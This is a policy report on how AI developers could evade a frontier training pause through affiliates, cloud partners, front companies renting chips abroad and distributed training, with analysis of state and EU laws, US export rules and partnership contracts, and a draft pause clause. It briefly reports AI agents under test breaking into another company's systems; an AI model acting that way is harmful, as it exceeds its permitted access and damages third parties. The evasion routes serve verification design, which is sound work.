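# Evading a frontier AI pause through affiliates, partners, overseas clusters and distributed training

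## What a pause would stop, and four ways training could continue elsewhere

A frontier AI pause is a commitment or rule to stop training AI models beyond a stated capability or a stated amount of computing. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day, and only a few companies can build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. A pause could be one company's pledge, a deal among rivals, a national law or a treaty. Pacing is a milder measure, under which developers slow capability gains but keep training. Either way, outsiders need a way to tell whether a developer has kept to the terms. Checking the developer's own buildings may not be enough, because training could continue in a subsidiary, at a partner firm, on chips rented abroad under another name, or across many small sites joined by ordinary internet links.

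### What a training run needs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across enormous quantities of data, and the training software adjusts the weights a little after each batch to reduce errors. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favor behavior that scored well. Reinforcement learning has also become a large undertaking, so a pause that named only pretraining would allow a lot of training to continue.

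A frontier training run needs a cluster, which is a set of chips networked to work on one job. The cluster must have tens of thousands of specialised chips, enough power to run them, and links fast enough for them to exchange results many times a minute. The developer also needs data, and staff who can keep the run going when hardware fails, which happens constantly at this scale.

Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision common in training, though in a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data; assume that it achieves 40 percent of its peak. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that American lawmakers have used as a threshold, then takes

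10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would finish in a little over three months. A cluster of 3,000 would need more than two and a half years, by which time the result would be of little interest to anyone at the frontier. Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents: a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, cooling and networking included, the larger cluster draws about 42 megawatts around the clock.

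These quantities explain why most verification proposals concentrate on compute, meaning chips and the computing power they supply. Weights and code fit on portable drives, and engineers take their know-how with them when they change employers. Chips are easier to track because they come from a handful of manufacturers, are expensive, and need electricity and cooling that other people can notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, limits its proposals to large-scale compute, which it defines as thousands of AI chips in use for several months. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of the example run. A threshold at that level would exempt most universities and small firms.

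Regulating compute has drawbacks. Training methods improve, so a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations each year, and a fixed ceiling on compute gradually becomes less restrictive. Even proof that a model stayed under the ceiling would not show whether the ceiling makes anyone safer, a question that Baker and colleagues leave for separate analysis. The chips that train models also run them for customers, so data centers would keep operating during a pause on training, and a verifier would have to work out what the machines were doing.

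### Four routes

Take an invented developer, Alder, which announces that it has stopped training models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Alder could have an affiliate do the training. An affiliate is a company that controls Alder, that Alder controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Suppose Alder's parent also owns a research firm in another country, with its own managers and its own data center lease. Some of Alder's engineers take jobs there, and the firm trains the next model and licenses it to Alder when the pause ends. Alder's statements about its own training all remain true. If the pause binds only the company that signed it, no one has violated it. If it also binds affiliates, a regulator with legal powers in both countries could find evidence of the arrangement in share registers and payrolls.

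A partner could also do the training. Alder has a long-standing agreement with a cloud company that supplies its chips and in return holds a copy of its models. When Alder stops, the partner continues training from the latest weights, with advice from Alder's staff on methods. It inherits work that a newcomer would have to pay for from the beginning. No common owner controls the two firms, so a rule about affiliates would not cover the partner. The partner has its own commercial reasons to continue, so this could happen even if Alder doesn't want it to.

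Alder could also rent chips through a newly registered firm in a third country. The firm hires 20,000 chips from a local data center operator with money Alder supplies through intermediaries, and Alder's engineers log in from their usual desks. No chips cross a border. The operator sees a customer who pays on time, and Alder, the beneficial owner (the firm that ultimately controls the customer), appears on no contract. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a supplier to establish who its customer is and to report certain uses, are the obvious remedy, but their value depends on how thoroughly the supplier investigates.

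Finally, instead of using one large cluster, Alder could divide the run among several dozen groups of chips in different towns or countries, each with fewer than a thousand chips and so too small to require reporting. Banking regulators have long dealt with customers who split deposits to avoid reporting, a practice they call structuring. Splitting a training run is technically difficult because ordinary internet connections carry far less data than the cables inside a cluster. The run would depend on low-communication methods, which let distant groups train one model while exchanging data rarely.

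Real evasion would probably combine these routes. An affiliate could rent chips abroad, and a partner could own some of the sites in a distributed run. The routes differ in what they hide. When an affiliate or a partner does the training, the chips may well sit in a well-known data center, but it may be unclear who the training is for. An operator who rents to a front company knows where the chips are but not who is using them. Only a distributed run hides the hardware itself, which makes it the hardest of the four for an outside inspector to detect, whatever its engineering problems.

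### Companies, states and the wording of a rule

A company that evades a national rule must hide from a government with subpoenas, tax records and inspectors. Its suppliers keep books, and it cannot jail an employee who talks. It also has to earn money from the model eventually, and a sudden jump in what its products can do would invite questions. If the pause is instead an agreement among rival companies, a company that evades it must deceive competitors who have no legal powers but who hire one another's engineers and study one another's releases closely.

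A state that evades a treaty starts from a far stronger position than a company does. It runs the customs service and supervises the power grid, it can classify the project and threaten anyone who discloses it, and it doesn't need to sell the result. Other governments must rely on their own intelligence services and on what the treaty lets inspectors see. Baker and colleagues count a method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal non-compliance. Evidence about companies therefore transfers poorly to states. For example, an identity check that stops a front company does little against a government that owns the cloud provider. A government could also sign a treaty and then deliberately ignore continued training by its leading company, which falls between the two cases.

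Alder could evade a pause by breaking the rule, such as by secretly training above the ceiling it accepted, or by doing something the rule doesn't prohibit. If the rule covers training "in the United States", a run in another country is lawful. If it limits each run separately, a developer might train up to the ceiling, stop, and begin a "new" run from the resulting weights. Better inspection helps against the secret run, but only a change in the rule's wording can prohibit the foreign one, because even an inspector with perfect information would find no violation. Estimates of how easily Alder could "get around" a pause therefore mean little unless we know what the pause covers.

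### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues divide a verifier's work into two tasks. The first is to check declared compute, meaning the uses a party has reported. The verifier checks that models and their outputs were produced as the party claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second is to rule out undeclared compute by accounting for everything that known AI data centers do and establishing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

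Suppose Alder reports 100,000 chips and says they all serve customers. Workload records, checked against power readings and network traffic, might show that 20,000 of them are training a model. Such checks resemble a financial audit, and one example would be a later audit of how a company allocates its compute. But if the 20,000 chips are in an unreported building, meters at the declared sites won't register them. To confirm that Alder is complying, the verifier would have to rule out unreported sites, using satellite images, sales records, informants or any other available evidence.

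For both tasks, the RAND paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could set up these personnel-based layers with relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices an evader has and how loyal they are. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research on them makes substantial progress. The layers that are ready now are therefore of uncertain strength, and the chance of detecting a given evasion route depends heavily on how many people it requires.

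### Pacing proposals and partial halts in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

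Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could see much that an annual audit would miss. But with a badge and a laptop at Alder, they would see only what Alder's staff do on Alder's systems. They would not see a partner's cluster or a front company's unless someone at Alder left a trace of it.

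The other leading developers quickly agreed in principle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, also said that development needed to slow. The same report lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Amodei ranked the options for international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, seemed the most feasible, followed by joint testing of models before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

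China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The complaint had some basis in the text, since Amodei had also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside the country. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that one cannot seek cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. The remote-access request concerns renting chips abroad, so governments were already disputing at least one of the four routes before anyone had agreed to a pause.

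On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these limits how much a company may train. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports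 that in December each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) goes further on legislation and opposes a pause more firmly than before. He proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, pace their capability gains and observe speed limits meant to stop short of full recursive self-improvement. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on verification, and it would weaken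 if democracies could confirm that their rivals had stopped as well. Companies could evade pacing rules too, because a company that must go slowly at home has the same four ways to go faster elsewhere.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training exercises and evaluations continued. OpenAI acted because of the Hugging Face break-in and tests suggesting that a forthcoming model might have "critical" cyber capabilities. Journalists described the announcement differently. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) called it a slowdown, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*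 (2026) called it a pause of "some" training, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company had paused its frontier training efforts. A treaty would have to define a pause more precisely. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written digest of a report in The Verge and so a weaker source, describes a broader halt from 20 September covering all training and evaluation of the company's top models.

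OpenAI imposed these halts on itself, chose what they covered and could end them at any time. It had no outside rule to evade, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a developer would act under a pause that others imposed. The evidence on evasion has to come from comparable cases, such as the contracts between developers and their partners, the smuggling of chips past export controls, and the weapons programs that Germany hid in the Soviet Union in the 1920s.

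## What laws and company pledges say about subsidiaries and foreign affiliates

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on frontier developers. None of these laws caps training, but they require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. Each law therefore has to define who the developer is, and anyone drafting a pause would probably borrow that definition. If Alder stopped training and a sister company abroad continued, the definition would determine whether anyone had broken a rule.

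### Who counts as the developer

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, and large developers have extra duties such as publishing a safety framework. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, even through intermediaries, which includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. SB 53 uses this definition only to add up revenue, so an affiliate does not take on Alder's duties merely by being an affiliate.

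Suppose Alder has $3 billion in annual revenue and its sister company has none. If the sister trains a model above the threshold, it immediately becomes a large frontier developer, because Alder's revenue counts toward its total, and it must publish its own framework. The sister's training run does not put Alder in breach of anything. But a foreign branch has no separate legal existence, so any model it trains counts as Alder's own.

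SB 53 counts computing operations more strictly. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that a developer applies to an earlier model, so Alder could not reset its count by restarting from finished weights. The same wording seems to cover a sister company that starts from Alder's weights. But Alder could hand over the weights without publishing anything, because giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it.

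New York's governor signed an amendment to the state's frontier AI law in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions of affiliate and large frontier developer, and adds a broad definition of "person" that includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". A prosecutor could argue that Alder and a sister company that trained a model together were such a group, and so one developer. The act also requires privately held large developers to name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of them, or did in the previous five years. Companies with a publicly traded parent need name only holders of 50 percent or more. The act applies only to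 models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, largely regardless of corporate ownership. A provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the act, treat a company as the provider if it has another company develop a model on its behalf and then markets that model. If Alder sold its sister company's model in the EU under Alder's name, Alder would be responsible for it, wherever either company was based. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

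The EU's test is poorly suited to a pause because it depends on whether a model has been placed on the EU market. A sister company could train a model and keep it outside Europe until the pause ended without meeting that test. The AI Act gives some early warning, because a developer that plans to sell in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training ends.

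Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If Alder's model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an independent company could add almost 10²⁶ more, a frontier-scale run by California's measure, without becoming a provider. This threshold doesn't apply to work that a sister company does on Alder's behalf, which counts as further development of Alder's own model. The European Commission suggests distinguishing the two cases by who controls the weights. It also lets developers exclude from their compute totals the compute spent on a parent model used for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A pause should not copy this exception, because an affiliate could then train the large model and Alder would have to count only the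 distillation.

### What a company's own framework commits it to

Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework) publish safety frameworks. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, and a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it. A subsidiary cannot commit its parent, so Google DeepMind's framework does not by itself bind Alphabet. A parent can make its subsidiaries follow its promise, but outsiders can hold the parent to that only if the promise mentions subsidiaries.

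SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so if Alder wrote a pause into its framework, it would be legally required to keep to it. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. However, the framework must cover only the developer's own frontier models. A sister company's model would come under the sister's framework, which need not mention a pause. Alder may also rewrite its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

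Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework. If Alder announced that it had stopped while directing its sister company's run, a state attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading even if it was literally true. Alder could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A pledge that listed the companies it covered would avoid this dispute.

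### What "control" means

Neither California's SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "control", which makes it hard to tell which companies belong to a corporate group. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, reads "affiliates" as potentially including major investors. Other California statutes are more specific. The state's consumer privacy law defines control as more than half of the voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or the power to exercise a controlling influence. *Health and Safety Code section 79875*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, or more than half of the voting power.

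Majority ownership is the easiest test of control to apply because it requires only the share register, but it misses founders whose shares carry extra votes. If founders hold 20 percent of a company's shares, each carrying ten votes, and every other share carries one, the founders have 200 of every 280 votes, or 71 percent. A test based on voting power counts them as controllers, but it misses an organization that holds no shares and has the right to appoint the directors. A test based on board appointments covers that organization, but it misses a lender or dominant customer whose withdrawal would close the company.

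Under a common-owner test, two companies count as affiliates only if the same owner controls each of them by one of these measures. If the same three funds each hold 20 percent of Alder and 20 percent of a foreign lab, the funds together own most of both companies, but no single fund controls either company. The power to direct a company in practice covers the most cases but is the hardest to prove. A regulator would need emails, contracts and witnesses, and would probably get them only after the training run had finished.

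### The 50 percent affiliates rule

US export controls are the closest working example of a rule that extends a restriction on one company to others in its corporate group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a license. Before September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches in the same country but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too, so a listed company could get around the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary.

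The affiliates rule (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 29 September and automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. In an example from BIS, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, although A and B's combined economic interest in D is only 25 percent. BIS treated a significant minority stake, or directors in common, as a "red flag" that obliged the exporter to investigate further. An exporter that could not determine the ownership had to resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception. Exporters were strictly liable, so an honest mistake was no defense.

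The Affiliates Rule applied for six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it for a year from 10 November 2025, as one of several concessions in trade talks with China. The suspension covered every country, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). China in turn suspended its October restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* notes. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the suspension restored the old test, which left legally distinct subsidiaries outside the restrictions.

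The rule was due to take effect again automatically in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

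Six weeks is too short to show whether an ownership rule stops evasion, especially since a temporary license exempted some transactions throughout. The episode is better evidence of how politics can undo such a rule. BIS had called the old test inadequate for national security, but within two months the government had traded the new one away. An affiliate clause in a pause would also affect many foreign companies, so their governments would have the same reason to bargain over it.

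The rule also follows ownership only downward from a listed company. If Alder were on the list, its subsidiaries would face restrictions, but its parent and sister would not. A rule on remote access to chips, which BIS issued in November 2026, does take parent companies into account. It applies to data centers that provide significant compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

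The table shows whom each text would cover if Alder were the developer, the provider or the listed company.

| Part of Alder's group | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | 50 percent rule (suspended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign branch | Yes, as part of Alder; New York also needs a link to the state | Yes, as part of Alder, if the model reaches the EU market | Yes; under the old test, only in Alder's own country |
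| Subsidiary | Its revenue counts; it has duties only if it trains a frontier model | Only if it markets a model itself; work for Alder counts as Alder's | Yes, if Alder owns at least half |
| Parent | Same as a subsidiary | Same as a subsidiary | No |
| Sister company | Same as a subsidiary | Same as a subsidiary | No, unless listed companies own at least half |

### Four hard cases

Suppose Alder holds 49 percent of a joint venture and a chip owner holds the rest. The 50 percent rule would not cover the venture, though an exporter would have to treat Alder's stake as a red flag. One more percentage point would bring the venture under that rule but would change very little under SB 53 or in the EU. Under SB 53, the answer depends on what counts as control, which the law does not define. By the Health and Safety Code's test, Alder would control the venture if a management contract let its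 staff decide what the venture trains, even with a minority of the votes. In the EU, the venture's work would count as Alder's if it was done on Alder's behalf.

If thirty of Alder's engineers leave, raise money elsewhere and train a model, their new company would not count as Alder's affiliate under any of the tests. If it had little revenue, it would also be exempt from the heavier duties in California and New York, including New York's requirement to disclose owners, which applies only to large developers. But most engineers who leave to start a company are not evading anything, and a rule that treated them all as part of Alder would stop people from changing jobs. Continuing links to Alder would be suspicious, such as money from Alder, a copy of its weights or an option for Alder to buy the new company.

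A merger can free a developer from a pause or extend the pause to its buyer, depending on how the pause is worded. If a large technology company with its own AI lab bought Alder during a pause that covered "Alder and its subsidiaries", the buyer's lab could still train, and Alder's staff could move there. If the pause covered "Alder and its affiliates", the buyer's lab would have to stop on the day the deal closed, which would make Alder very hard to sell. The buyer could also purchase Alder's weights and equipment instead of the company, leaving Alder an empty shell that still honors its pledge. New York would learn of such a sale, because a large developer must renew its disclosure when ownership of a model changes hands.

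Finally, an investor with 20 percent of Alder might finance a lab in another country. On Steptoe's reading of SB 53, a major investor might count as Alder's affiliate, but this would affect only the revenue total. The 50 percent rule would not cover the lab. The EU would treat the lab as a provider in its own right because the model would be the lab's. Treating the lab as separate from Alder seems reasonable if the investor is simply backing two competitors, but it would be wrong if the money came with an agreement that Alder would later license the result. Share registers would not show such an agreement.

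### A clause that covers the group

A pause clause would need to combine a test of ownership with a ban on helping others to train. In plain words, it might run as follows:

> The signatory and every company in its group will not train a model above the ceiling anywhere in the world, and will not fund, staff or direct anyone else who does, or supply them with model weights. The group includes every company that controls the signatory, is controlled by it, or shares its controller. A company controls another if it holds at least half of the shares or votes, can choose most of the directors, or decides in practice what the other trains. Holdings across the group are added together. All the compute that goes into a model counts toward the ceiling, whoever supplied it, including compute used for any earlier model it builds on. Anyone who acquires the signatory's weights or training business takes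 on these duties. The signatory will publish a list of its group and of everyone who holds 5 percent or more of it, and will report changes within 30 days.

In the hard cases, much of the restriction comes from the ban on helping others. It would stop Alder from lending engineers to the 49 percent venture or weights to the spin-out, whether or not Alder controls either company. It would not restrict former employees who work independently or the investor who holds 20 percent.

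The usual objection to rules of this kind is the compliance burden. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* described exporters' new duty to investigate their counterparties' ownership as "eye-popping". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that lifting the rule would save only 245 license applications in a year. That figure excludes customer checks that don't lead to an application, which probably make up most of the burden. A pause should be less burdensome, because there are few frontier developers and each would report on its own corporate group rather than investigate other companies.

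Enforcing a pause across borders is a more serious problem. Alder cannot give orders to its parent, and a California court may have no power over a sister company in another country, where the government may want the training to continue. The 50 percent rule got around this by restricting exporters, and the EU sets conditions on access to its market. A pause could likewise deny chips or customers to any corporate group in which one member kept training. That would hurt a company that depends on both, but it would have little effect on a state-backed lab that has its own chips and no plans to sell abroad.

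Companies with minority stakes can also fairly complain that a shareholder with 15 percent of a lab cannot stop a training run and may not hear of it. The clause should therefore punish such a shareholder only for knowingly helping with one. It would still leave a large exception for commercial partners such as Alder's cloud company, which are outside the corporate group. A ban on supplying weights would come too late for a partner that already had them.

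## What partnership contracts let other firms do with a paused developer's models

Frontier developers share their models with the companies that supply their chips. OpenAI's main partner has been Microsoft, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. All three own very large data centers and train their own models. None owns close to a majority of the developer it backs, so a pause that covers only the developer's corporate group would probably leave them free to continue developing models. Their progress would depend on what the developer has already shared and what their contracts let them do with it.

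### What a partner could inherit

A partner that holds the weights can skip pretraining and go straight to reinforcement learning, or continue pretraining on new data. Suppose Alder's last model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a successor would take 6 × 10²⁶ from scratch. If all the earlier training carries over, the partner needs only another 3 × 10²⁶ and saves half the compute. For a successor that would take 3 × 10²⁷, the same weights save a tenth. On this simple accounting, the larger the successor, the smaller the share of compute that old weights save.

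Compute savings were larger in some experiments that used a trained model to help train a new one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects results published between 2018 and 2024. In one set of reinforcement-learning experiments, reusing an earlier model cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saved between 20 and 76 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that when a developer reuses a model, regulators allow for up to about a tenfold saving, so that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP might count as 10²⁶. They warn that most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings. Many involved game-playing programs or small language models, which are a poor guide to frontier training.

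Research results may be worth as much as weights, and they stay useful longer. A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability does so in every later run, whoever carries it out. Knowing which ideas failed is useful too. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models used only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A partner with OpenAI's results could skip many of the experiments that used the rest.

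Training code, data and staff mostly save a partner time and money rather than FLOP. Good code spares the partner months of debugging on a cluster that costs millions of dollars a day. The partner can copy a data set in hours, although the publishers and contractors who supplied the data may not have agreed to a transfer. Experienced staff can tell early that a run is going wrong, a skill that is hard to write down. A pause that blocked only the transfer of weights would still let the code, data and staff move to the partner.

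### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented of these partnerships because the companies have announced its main terms. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of its for-profit company and had rights to its models and products through 2032. Microsoft also had rights to research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models. These rights would end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work.

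Weights, model architecture and the code for fine-tuning and running models did not count as research, and Microsoft kept its rights to them. But models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use did count as research. A paused developer might well have a strong unreleased model, and Microsoft's rights to such a model would have fallen under the research terms, which could expire sooner.

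OpenAI also agreed that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which implies that Microsoft could not do so freely before. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", so Microsoft could have trained at least one model beyond the October 2025 frontier while staying within them.

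A clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI used a contested definition of AGI to determine when some of Microsoft's rights would end. Simon Willison, a software developer who has traced the clause's history, notes that an earlier version tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. In February 2026 the companies jointly confirmed that the definition and the process for declaring AGI had not changed, but two months later they dropped the clause.

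The latest terms appear to be those OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft's license also no longer depends on how far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI announced nothing in April about research rights, compute thresholds or Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI. The compute thresholds applied only until someone declared AGI, so they may have disappeared with the AGI clause, or the companies may have kept them in some other form.

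| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 | If OpenAI paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models, with weights and fine-tuning code | Rights through 2032 | Through 2032, not exclusive | Microsoft could keep selling them; its right to train from them is less certain |
| Models kept inside OpenAI | Research rights, to 2030 or AGI | Not announced | Microsoft might claim a model that OpenAI had decided not to release |
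| Confidential methods | Research rights, to 2030 or AGI | Not announced | Microsoft might use whatever OpenAI had learned before it stopped |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Allowed, alone or with others | Not announced | It could continue |
| Compute limit on models built with OpenAI's IP | Well above the leading systems of the day | Not announced | It would probably not stop the next model |
| Training data and staff | Not announced | Not announced | Separate contracts and employment law would decide |

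It is unclear whether Microsoft may train a successor from OpenAI's weights. The October thresholds suggest that it may, since the companies probably wouldn't have capped the compute for models built with OpenAI's IP if Microsoft had no right to build them. But a license for "models and products" could also cover only running and adapting them. In October OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", and it could argue that these guardrails include respecting a pause. Microsoft could answer that the phrase concerns how it deploys a model, not whether it trains another. A pause should be designed to work whichever company is right.

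Microsoft could also continue without OpenAI's IP. By June 2026 it had frontier models of its own (Sweezy 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). On its earnings call for the quarter to June, Microsoft told investors that its Maia 200 chip supported both OpenAI's models and the in-house ones. If a pause reduced OpenAI's need for chips, Microsoft could use some of them for its own models.

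Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI may now license the same models to other companies. Amazon is one obvious candidate, since it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Every further license that includes the weights would give a copy to another company that a pause on OpenAI alone would not bind.

### What Amazon and Google have agreed with Anthropic

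Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and much more is now known about its partnerships, mostly about money. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 percent, though each investor can waive its own cap. Neither gets much say through its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that generally carries no votes.

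Both partners sell Claude, Anthropic's model, through their clouds. A cloud company that serves a model normally has the weights on its machines, although encryption and contract terms may restrict who can open or reuse them. Zinner also reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. A right to use a model is different from a right to train a successor from it. Anthropic has announced no equivalent of the October 2025 list that sorted OpenAI's IP into weights, code and research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but that Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements. A verifier would need to read the unredacted contracts before a pause began.

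The financial terms would make a pause expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Payment is due as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Zinner adds that, apart from some undelivered Microsoft capacity, Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to put it right. A voluntary pause by Anthropic would not be grounds for ending them. Further financing from Amazon depends on compute milestones, and financing from Google depends partly on revenue, so a long pause could reduce the money coming in while the bills continued.

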